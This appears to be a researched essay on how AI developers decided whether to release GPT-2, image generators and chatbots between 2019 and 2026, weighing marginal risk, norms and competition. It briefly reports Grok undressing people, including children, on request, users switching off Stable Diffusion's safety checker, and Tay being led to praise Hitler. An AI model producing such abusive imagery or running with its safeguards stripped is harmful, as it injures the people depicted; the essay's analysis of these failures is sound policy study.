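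In February OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It promised further discussion in six months but did not promise to release the full model. In May it began to call its approach a staged release and published a version with 355 million parameters. It released a version with 774 million on 20 August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned. Staff monitored online forums where people had previously organised disinformation or abuse. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do so. Most of the people discussing misuse lacked the skill to attempt it. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that this monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated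 criminals.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, in a test where half the samples were machine-written. If it made errors at the same rate on a website where one post in a hundred was machine-written, it would correctly flag 95 out of 10,000 posts and wrongly flag 495. Humans would have written about five in six of the flagged posts.

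The finding that most directly favoured release came from Cornell University researchers, who asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories out of 10. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. It said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. OpenAI was reasoning about marginal risk, but it was comparing the full model with one it had itself released in August. The increase from the model it released in May was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. A developer that considers only what the next stage adds can end up releasing, in small steps, a model it would have refused to release all at once.

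### The student who changed his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 model. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on it, according to his *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never used this type of model before. Google's research cloud programme gave him the computing power, which he told Shevlane was worth around $43,000. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

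Leahy also wrote to OpenAI, and by the next day he was talking to its head of policy, Jack Clark. Clark explained how propagandists might use such a model, mentioning Russia's social media campaign during the annexation of Crimea. After they talked, Leahy took the danger more seriously but was still inclined to publish.

He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris told him that publishing this model would probably do little direct harm, but he worried about the precedent. Developers of far more powerful systems would need time to make them safe, and they would be less likely to take it if others rushed to publish whatever a cautious developer held back. Leahy changed his mind completely, and did not want to become known as the first person to break the norm.

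Leahy held back to help establish a better norm, which is what Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs try to persuade people to do. He wasn't conforming to an existing norm, since he described the field's default as "publish everything or we will make fun of you". The threshold model doesn't explain his decision well either, because the number of developers that had released a full-sized model was zero both before and after the two calls.

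Leahy probably withheld a less capable model than he first thought. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he admitted several mistakes in testing it, including letting training text into the test data, and it turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. He argued that the model's quality made little difference to whether to publish it.

### The students who published

On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students in computer science at Brown University, published their own full-sized copy of GPT-2. On standard tests of word prediction, it generally did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. They were the first to publish a model of this quality, and so the first defectors in this case.

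Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave their reasons for releasing their copy of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that delay could work only if the model was hard to rebuild, but two students with no experience of language modelling had rebuilt it, and many others could do the same. They also argued that defenders needed a large language model because such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and less for anyone willing to use slower machines.

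An earlier version of the students' post gave a figure of $500,000. Shevlane found that this was the value of all the free computing they had used over ten attempts, the first of which turned out best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have copied the model for under $10,000. Even $50,000 was little for a government or a large criminal group, so the students were right that withholding the model could not stop the most capable attackers for long. But withholding it could still delay people with less money and skill, and publishing the weights ended that delay for everyone.

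Their argument about defence is weaker. OpenAI had already published a large set of GPT-2's outputs in May, including text from the full model, so that researchers could train detectors without the model. OpenAI later got better results from a detector built on RoBERTa, a public model that isn't designed to generate text, than from one of equal size built on GPT-2. But researchers who wanted to study how attackers might adapt the model did need the weights.

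Google supplied computing power for this project as well as Leahy's. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the Google team was happy to help but asked the students to publish quietly because Leahy's announcement had drawn too much attention. The team wanted researchers to write papers using Google's chips, since code for training a large model has to suit a particular kind of hardware, and people who later use the code tend to stay with that hardware. NVIDIA, which sells competing chips, published code for training even larger models. Both companies therefore had a commercial reason to make GPT-2 easier to copy, whatever they decided about releasing their own language models.

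### Grover, CTRL and the companies that waited

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a set of models for writing fake news, to study how to detect it. In May 2019 they published the smaller versions, the training code and the detectors. They held back the largest version but sent it to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

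Zellers did not think the largest model was dangerous, because the detectors worked well. He held it back because some colleagues disagreed and he did not want to "rub people the wrong way". In September his team released it to everyone, explaining on the project's page that other large models were now public and so releasing this one would do little harm. This release fits the definition of a follower better than any other in 2019. Zellers had waited to avoid his colleagues' disapproval, but he justified the release by its low marginal risk. Other developers' releases had reduced both the disapproval he could expect and the risk his model would add.

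In the same month the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that was easier to steer than GPT-2. A user could ask, for example, for text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was unlikely to be misused because it was so hard to control. Salesforce defended its decision at length, saying that publication let others check its results and prepare defences, and that scientists' voluntary moratoriums were not enough to prevent misuse. It had also consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaign groups together, but not OpenAI's policy team. Salesforce would hardly have gone to so much trouble if it had felt free to publish as usual, so OpenAI had evidently created some expectation of caution.

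Other companies waited for OpenAI. Hugging Face, then building a chatbot, wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. This is about as close as any company has come to publishing a threshold for release, and it depended entirely on what one other developer released. AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues there, though it considered the fake-news risk exaggerated. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters but withheld the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity.

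### Did the copies force the final release?

| Date in 2019 | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| February | Releases 124 million parameters | |
| May | Releases 355 million | Grover's team withholds its largest model |
| June | | Leahy decides not to publish |
| 20 August | Releases 774 million, plans to release the rest "in a few months" | |
| 22 August | | Gokaslan and Cohen publish 1.5 billion |
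| September | | Salesforce publishes CTRL; Grover's team publishes its largest model |
| 5 November | Releases 1.5 billion | |

OpenAI had announced its release plan two days before the students' copy, OpenGPT-2, came out, so the copy cannot have caused the plan. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August but said it had "continued with our original staged release plan". "Original" is not quite accurate, because OpenAI had no such plan in February.

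Yet the prospect of copies had shaped that plan from early on. In May OpenAI listed how likely others were to replicate GPT-2, and when, among the factors in its decisions. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Cameron later admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release.

The published copies also made it harder for OpenAI to change course. In August it had said that misuse of the 774-million model, or a worrying result from one of its research partners, could still alter its plan. But once a slightly weaker copy of the full model was available on 22 August, withholding the official version would not have kept that copy from the public. Even if the students had published nothing, OpenAI would probably have released the full model in late 2019 unless it had found serious misuse. Replication by others seems to have influenced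 the decision mainly through what OpenAI expected them to do and what it privately knew about their work.

### Prudence, publicity or a barrier to research

Researchers argued about OpenAI's decision all year. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it because fake text had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, thought withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. The EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld it, but objected to hinting at dangers without giving evidence.

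Shevlane explains why people were almost bound to suspect OpenAI of seeking publicity. A laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, and many researchers considered GPT-2 an ordinary advance. On one standard test of word prediction, it had improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.5 (lower is better). But small gains on a test can produce a large change in what people can do with a model, and GPT-2's long passages of coherent text were new.

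OpenAI replied that it was running an experiment. It had said in February that it was not sure the decision was right, but that the field would eventually need to think about when to publish. Cameron's account broadly supports this, since staff wanted attention at least partly for the idea of withholding. But the company received attention as well as the idea, and the two are hard to separate.

The complaint about research is better supported. Some journalists tried the full model before most researchers could. In August OpenAI named only four outside groups that were studying the larger models. Its standard agreement required partners to send OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them to a publisher. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Zellers thought not releasing the model was the greatest danger, because researchers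 would have no defense when attackers built better ones.

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) traces such disagreements to beliefs about how large the risks are, whether restriction works, and whether future systems will need stricter norms. The people trying to influence Leahy and the public in 2019 often argued about different things. Clark talked to Leahy about the risks, Gokaslan and Cohen argued that restriction did not work, and Shlegeris persuaded Leahy with a point about future systems. Evidence that nobody had misused GPT-2 would therefore not have settled the matter for Shlegeris.

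The debate produced few firm rules. Guests at a dinner held by OpenAI and the Partnership on AI in March 2019 could not agree whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing research. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, but a researcher could describe a danger in the statement and still publish the model's weights. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended that other conferences require these statements too, but warned that they could become a mere stamp of approval.

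The fears about GPT-2 itself have faded. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 anyone could train its smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20. Looking back that year, Clark compared the decision to trading on financial markets, where someone can correctly predict what will happen but get the timing wrong. Others revived the comparison in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

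### From GPT-3 back to open weights

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer it through a paid programming interface and did not release the weights. OpenAI said it chose this approach because the fees would fund research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and it could cut off customers who misused it. The size also made GPT-3 far more expensive to copy, so two students with borrowed computing could no longer reproduce OpenAI's latest model in a summer.

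OpenAI later said that its approach had reduced harm compared with "a more hands-off approach", but admitted that it had sometimes been slow to act where it had no clear policy. But hosting also brings in money, so how long this restriction lasted is poor evidence that the norm OpenAI promoted in 2019 had taken hold. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that the industry abandoned gradual release and instead added safeguards before releasing models.

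In 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open alternatives. It published a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, in February 2022. Leahy argued in 2021 that well-funded organisations could already build such models, and that safety researchers without much money needed one to study. His restraint over GPT-2 evidently did not come from a general objection to open weights.

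In May 2022 Meta released OPT, a family of models whose largest version matched GPT-3 in size. Meta let anyone download smaller versions but made researchers apply for the largest. *Decoding Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that the developers cited bias and misuse as reasons for starting with the research community. Meta used a similar arrangement for LLaMA in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan. That July Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, and use it commercially. The leak had shown that requiring applications did little to keep the weights from spreading, but Meta also stood to gain by giving businesses a free alternative to OpenAI's products, so the leak may not have been decisive.

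OpenAI did not follow Meta for another two years. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a strong reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that this version added little to what other open models could already do. The timing suggests that competition prompted the release, and that the open models already available made it easier to justify. OpenAI still withheld the weights of GPT-5, a stronger model it launched two days after gpt-oss.

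## Image generators: DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

After GPT-2, OpenAI waited almost six years before it published the weights of another language model. Image generators opened up much faster. In August 2022, less than five months after OpenAI first showed DALL-E 2, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of a similar system, Stable Diffusion. OpenAI ended the waiting list for DALL-E 2 five weeks later, but Google kept two comparable systems out of general use for well over a year. OpenAI had started to let more people in before Stable Diffusion came out, so that release can explain only part of OpenAI's decision to widen access. Developers also held back the ability to make realistic pictures of real people, and some of those limits remain.

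### Three systems with few users or none

An image generator turns a written description into a picture. DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. Like Voice Engine, they work by removing random noise step by step.

OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It called the system a research project and not a commercial product, as Fortune (2022) reported. OpenAI removed explicit images from the training data, filtered requests and had people review the results to prevent propaganda, racist memes and pornography.

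*AI can now create any image in seconds, bringing wonder and danger* (Tiku, 2022) reports that about 25 outside researchers tested DALL-E 2 before its release and advised OpenAI not to let users generate realistic faces or upload photographs of faces. OpenAI allowed realistic faces anyway. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, said that removing them would have prevented the company from learning how to offer them safely. OpenAI asked users not to share pictures of realistic faces, but dropped that rule in June.

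In May OpenAI began to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, and it hoped to go faster as its confidence grew. At 1,000 a week, admitting a million people would have taken 19 years. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the pictures users downloaded or shared. Reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flagged pictures as violations, which is at most 1.5 in every 10,000 downloaded or shared. But the early users were a selected group who knew OpenAI was watching, so the figure is a poor guide to what the public would do.

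Google announced Imagen in May and a second system, Parti, in June. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022), which introduced Imagen, cited "harassment and misinformation spread" among the reasons for releasing neither code nor a public demo. It also cited problems with the model's training data and output. Nearly half of the 860 million training images came from a public collection in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Its pictures of people were also less realistic than those of other subjects. When raters had to choose between an Imagen picture and a real photograph, they judged Imagen's more realistic about 39 per cent of the time, and about 44 per cent when the pictures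 contained no people.

The Parti paper, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), raised similar concerns and also warned about deepfakes. Because of these concerns, its developers used animals instead of people in many of their examples. They decided not to release their models, code or data "at this time", and planned to measure the model's biases and work on filters.

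A rival's release lowers the marginal risk of misuse from releasing Google's Imagen, but it doesn't make Imagen's portraits less biased. A company worried about bias therefore has less reason to follow a rival's release than one worried about misuse.

### The start-ups go first

By June the public already had DALL-E Mini, a much cruder imitation that became popular while OpenAI was still restricting access (The Algorithmic Bridge, *DALL·E Mini Won—But Now OpenAI Is About to Open DALL·E 2*). On 12 July the start-up Midjourney opened a far better generator to everyone through the chat service Discord. Midjourney was the first defector if release means letting anyone make convincing pictures from a description. Its chief executive, David Holz, told Tiku that "PG-13 is what we usually tell people" about its content rules. Its Discord server soon reached the two-million-member limit.

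Eight days after Midjourney opened, OpenAI said it would invite a million people from its waiting list over the coming weeks. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the company attributed the wider release to safety improvements based on what it had learned from the preview. It also began charging users, who got some free credits each month and could pay $15 for about 460 more pictures, or 3.3 cents each.

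Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers in early August. Someone leaked the weights, and on 22 August the company released them to everyone. Emad Mostaque, who led the project, told Tiku that restrictions like OpenAI's showed a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users".

| Date in 2022 | OpenAI | Google | Start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Previews DALL-E 2 to 200 people | | |
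| May | Admits up to 1,000 people a week | Announces Imagen, withholds it | |
| June | Lets users share realistic faces | Announces Parti, withholds it | |
| July | Starts to invite a million people and to charge | | Midjourney opens to everyone |
| August | | | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights |
| September | Allows editing of photos with faces, ends the waiting list | | |
| November | Opens DALL-E to software developers | Lets the public try Imagen for two narrow tasks | |

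### What Stability AI could not take back

Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on a home computer. It removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, which has about 48 times fewer numbers than the full picture, and then expands the result. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of video memory, which many gaming computers had.

The company did include safeguards. Its licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and a separate program checked each finished picture and blocked unwanted ones. But according to the announcement, users could "readily" adjust this check. They could also delete it, as with open-weight voice models. OpenAI's checks, by contrast, run on its own servers. For a recent model, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* lists one check on the request, one on any uploaded picture and one on the result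 before the user sees it.

In autumn 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew compared the results in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive pictures, but people were already using Stable Diffusion to make realistic pornography. DALL-E 2's filters were looser than this suggests. Tiku was able to upload and edit pictures of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, which should have triggered a warning, and to generate protesters breaking down the gates of the White House. However, OpenAI could fix such flaws in the filters for every user at once.

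Open weights also let users train the model on new faces. In August 2022 Google researchers published DreamBooth, a method for training an image generator to depict a particular person using three to five photographs. Google didn't release its code, but outsiders soon adapted the method to Stable Diffusion. Someone could then use it at home with pictures of a classmate, and filters on rivals' websites couldn't prevent this.

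Midjourney and Stability AI could not respond to abuse in the same way. In July a Midjourney user reported finding child pornography on the service and said that staff had fixed the problem. The company had 40 moderators and added more filters. When people used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of the climate activist Greta Thunberg in a bikini, Mostaque said that people who used technology unethically "should be ashamed" and pointed to new software for blocking unsafe images, but Stability AI could not install it on other people's computers. In November the company released a second version trained on far fewer explicit images, but many users kept using the first.

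### Why OpenAI opened up

OpenAI loosened its rules in September without naming a competitor as a reason. On 19 September it let users upload and edit photographs with faces, which it had listed in July among the things it blocked. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quotes OpenAI as citing "improvements in our safety system" and demand from users, including a surgeon who showed patients the likely results of reconstructive surgery. Nine days later OpenAI ended the waiting list. Its announcement, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), reports that more than 1.5 million people were already using the system and again credits better safety systems, along with lessons from real use.

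This account is fairly believable for the waiting list. OpenAI had said in May that it hoped to admit people faster, and it started inviting a million people in July, a month before Stable Diffusion's public release. Midjourney is also unlikely to have caused the July expansion, since OpenAI could hardly have set up billing and support for a million customers in eight days, although it may have seen competitors coming. Ending the list in September was a smaller step than the July expansion, but OpenAI had not published a date for it. Michigan Public (2022) reported in July that it was unclear whether DALL-E would ever be fully open to the public.

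The change on faces is harder to explain by safeguards alone. Four weeks after Stable Diffusion let anyone with a good graphics card edit faces, OpenAI reversed a rule it had defended two months earlier. It did not say how much its filters had improved. Lost business and lower marginal risk would each explain the timing, and no internal document shows which mattered more. However, OpenAI kept its ban on pictures of celebrities and politicians, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought Stable Diffusion had made all such rules pointless.

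The developers were certainly competing for users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #3* reported that by the end of September most people interested in image generators either had access to DALL-E or were using Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and described DALL-E as less attractive than it had been in April. One of its rivals was now free, but OpenAI kept charging $15 for 460 pictures, so it seems to have competed more by removing restrictions than by cutting its price. When it opened DALL-E to software developers in November, it charged about 2 cents for a full-size picture.

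Casper and colleagues think the influence also ran the other way, from OpenAI to Stability AI, which confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a main inspiration. They blame OpenAI for proving that such a system was possible and publishing many of the details. OpenAI had warned in its own risk document, quoted by the AI Incident Database, that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in the technology.

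"Copycat" is too strong a word for Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says the model built on earlier work by its lead developers, Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach, who had published the compression method in December 2021, four months before OpenAI showed DALL-E 2. Mostaque put the cost of training at about $600,000. Because the method and training data were public and a start-up could afford the training, someone would probably have released a similar model within a year or so even if OpenAI had kept DALL-E 2 secret. When a reader made this objection, the three replied that such generators were probably inevitable but need not have come so soon, and that a delay would have given regulators time to prepare. This seems right, but a preview can only have advanced the date by months.

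### Google's longer wait

In November 2022 Google let the public try Imagen through an experimental app, where users could design a themed city or a dancing monster from a limited choice of words but could not request pictures of people. Google added image generation to an experimental version of its search engine for some American users in October 2023, and to its chatbot in February 2024. The chatbot release came about 20 months after Google announced Imagen and 17 months after the release of Stable Diffusion, and by then Google was also competing with ChatGPT.

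Google kept Imagen unreleased even after OpenAI and two start-ups released their image generators. It lost little by waiting in 2022, because hardly anyone chose a search engine for its ability to generate images. Google also had a much larger reputation to protect than Midjourney did, and its stated concerns about bias remained.

Those worries turned out to be well founded, in a way Google had not expected. Three weeks after the 2024 launch, Google stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people because users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War had got racially diverse ones. Google had tuned the system to avoid the bias that Saharia and colleagues described, and had overcorrected. It brought back pictures of people for some paying users in August 2024. OpenAI had added a similar correction to DALL-E 2 in July 2022 without a comparable scandal.

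### Pictures of real people

A ban on realistic pictures of public figures prevents deception but also blocks satire, whereas few people would defend breaking a ban on sexualised pictures of real people, which protects them from abuse.

OpenAI kept the ban on public figures after it ended the waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes several layers of protection for the 2023 model, including refusals by ChatGPT before a request reached the image generator. Elon Musk's company xAI was less restrictive. In August 2024 it added image generation to Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X, and users soon posted realistic fakes of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris during their presidential campaign. The pictures came from a model by Black Forest Labs, a start-up that Rombach and Esser had co-founded after Stable Diffusion.

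Seven months later, on 25 March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator. It stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures and let those people opt out instead. OpenAI (2025) explained the change in an addendum to the model's safety report. The company still tried to block sexual and hateful pictures, and realistic pictures of famous children. An executive said it wanted to move from blanket refusals to rules aimed at preventing real harm, and did not want to judge who was important enough to be protected.

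OpenAI's change came after Grok, but there is little evidence that Grok caused it. OpenAI had already loosened its general rules on what its models would discuss in February 2025. The addendum says it covers "marginal risks", apparently meaning risks beyond those of OpenAI's own earlier image and video products, not beyond what Grok allowed. OpenAI had used the same kind of comparison for the last stage of GPT-2's release. Grok may have helped by making fake pictures of politicians so common that another source of them drew little attention.

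Video generators went through a similar sequence. Google and Meta announced systems in autumn 2022 without releasing them, and start-ups such as Runway opened theirs to the public in 2023. OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 but did not release it until December, after several competitors had launched. At first, OpenAI let only some users upload pictures of people. For the second version, in 2025, living people had to record themselves and agree before others could put them in a video, much as OpenAI requires for cloned voices.

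### Grok in 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would undress people in ordinary photographs on request, and they used it on photographs of women, celebrities, politicians and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

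X first responded by warning users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of making child abuse images with Grok. This was the company's first such suit, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mostaque had also held users responsible in 2022, but xAI, unlike Stability AI, runs its model itself and could have refused the requests.

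Regulators and victims have mostly blamed the company:

- In January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X. It can fine the company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) notes. The European Commission is investigating too.
- Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who had campaigned against AI pornography, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. She says it made sexualised images and an abusive video of her, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).
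- In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and its parent company, SpaceX. They argue that Musk's companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, as AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports.

This pressure has changed xAI's product less than one might expect. The company promised tighter controls after the scandal, but an investigation still found sexualised deepfakes in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

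There is no sign that another large developer followed xAI in letting users undress people in photographs. These companies probably expect that sexualised pictures of real people, above all of children, would bring lawsuits and drive away customers and staff, and that these losses would far outweigh any earnings. The backlash against xAI is another good reason to refuse, but it can't be the main one, because OpenAI and Google had rules against sexual images long before it. Marginal risk can't be the main reason either, since anyone willing to install Stable Diffusion has been able to make such pictures since 2022.

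The restraint is no longer voluntary in the European Union, where a ban on AI tools for making people appear naked took effect in the first week of December 2026.

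## Chatbots: Google's LaMDA, Anthropic's Claude and the release of ChatGPT

Google moved much faster with chatbots than with image generators. It opened its chatbot, Bard, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had built a comparable system by 2021 but had repeatedly refused to release it. Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, finished its own chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back to avoid starting a race.

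Reporters later saw slides from this period in which Google planned to accept more risk. No other case so far has such direct evidence that one developer's release changed another's standard for releasing. It is harder to tell whether Google changed its plans because it feared losing business or because it had learned that the public would tolerate a chatbot that makes things up.

### What Google had by 2021

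Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project. Google described it in a 2020 research paper under the name Meena. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, joined the project. The team gave the system more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference, including one in which it answered as the dwarf planet Pluto.

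According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the team behind Meena had asked to release the chatbot, even if only in the limited way that OpenAI had released GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager for Meena, said that Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google thus rejected a form of release that OpenAI had meant as an example of caution.

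De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Google ran experiments but would not offer a public demo. Pichai asked the two to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA, and they left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character. In May 2022, Google again considered releasing a version of LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, said it dropped the idea after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient began to cause controversy inside the company. That August, Google let the public try a limited version in an experimental app.

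### Why Google refused

Google says it delayed releasing LaMDA because the model wasn't good enough. In The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*, Pichai recalls that the version Lemoine talked to was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had not refined it enough with human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those they rate highly.

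Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said OpenAI had been collecting such ratings from its users for two years (*Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). He did not think OpenAI's underlying technology was necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. If he is right, Google's restraint may have helped keep LaMDA unready, because a company that doesn't release a chatbot gets little of the feedback it needs to improve one.

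Nemade's less flattering explanation, in Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, is that Google's leaders worried about public relations and remembered Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenager. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it less than a day later, after users got it to praise Hitler.

Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an advert, as Grant and Metz pointed out in December 2022. Google could also be liable for harmful or plagiarised content if it gave a single answer instead of a page of links. Its leaders had safety, reputational and financial reasons to wait, so they never had to decide which mattered most.

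### Anthropic's reason for waiting

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished training Claude. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune but chose to keep testing Claude internally. Amodei has since said he feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), and Perrigo thinks it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

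Anthropic held Claude back because it worried that a release would speed up its competitors, whereas Google had worried about what its chatbot might say. Anthropic's reason for waiting would disappear as soon as another developer did so, which made its threshold about 1. Once ChatGPT had sped up those competitors, releasing Claude would add much less. Anthropic made this argument itself when it began to offer Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Of the four ways one release can prompt another, this is closest to marginal risk.

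Amodei compares his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, but a company playing that game purely for profit would have released Claude in 2022, when a release looked profitable and Anthropic had no rival on the market. The decision to wait is therefore hard to explain by competition alone. It is also hard to explain by a norm, since few outsiders knew Anthropic had anything to withhold.

This account calls for some caution because Amodei gave these interviews years later, on behalf of a company that sells itself on safety, and Perrigo notes that withholding Claude earned the company credibility among people worried about AI. The decision achieved little, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

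### Two releases that nobody followed

Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022. It made racist remarks, but Meta defended it and left it online. Few people liked it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". For example, Meta had directed it to change the subject if someone asked about religion.

On 15 November Meta launched Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, and promised that it could summarise research, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Scientists soon showed that it also produced convincing nonsense, and Meta took down the public demo after three days, as VentureBeat recounted a year later. The Conversation noted that the model's code was still available to anyone, so the capability remained available after the demo closed.

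BlenderBot 3 and Galactica do not appear to have moved Google closer to its threshold for release, which suggests that releases do not all have the same effect. BlenderBot 3 came from a company with a reputation similar to Google's, which should have made it an especially good precedent for anyone afraid of blame, but it attracted so little interest that Google lost nothing by ignoring it. The reaction to Galactica gave other companies a reason to hold back. There is also no sign that Google changed course because of the chatbots that Character released in 2022.

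ChatGPT was not the first public chatbot. OpenAI was the first to abandon restraint only if release means offering a capable assistant that will attempt almost any request. ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress or discuss the concept of falsehoods in the Quran, and more than a million people used it in its first five days. Google responded to OpenAI's release rather than to the earlier one by Meta, a larger and more established company. This is what one would expect if Google cared more about how many customers a rival could reach than about having a respectable precedent.

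### From ChatGPT to Bard

Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, told research and safety executives on the council that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by Communications Today, describes a recording in which Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group and attended the meeting, summarised Walker's message as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line."

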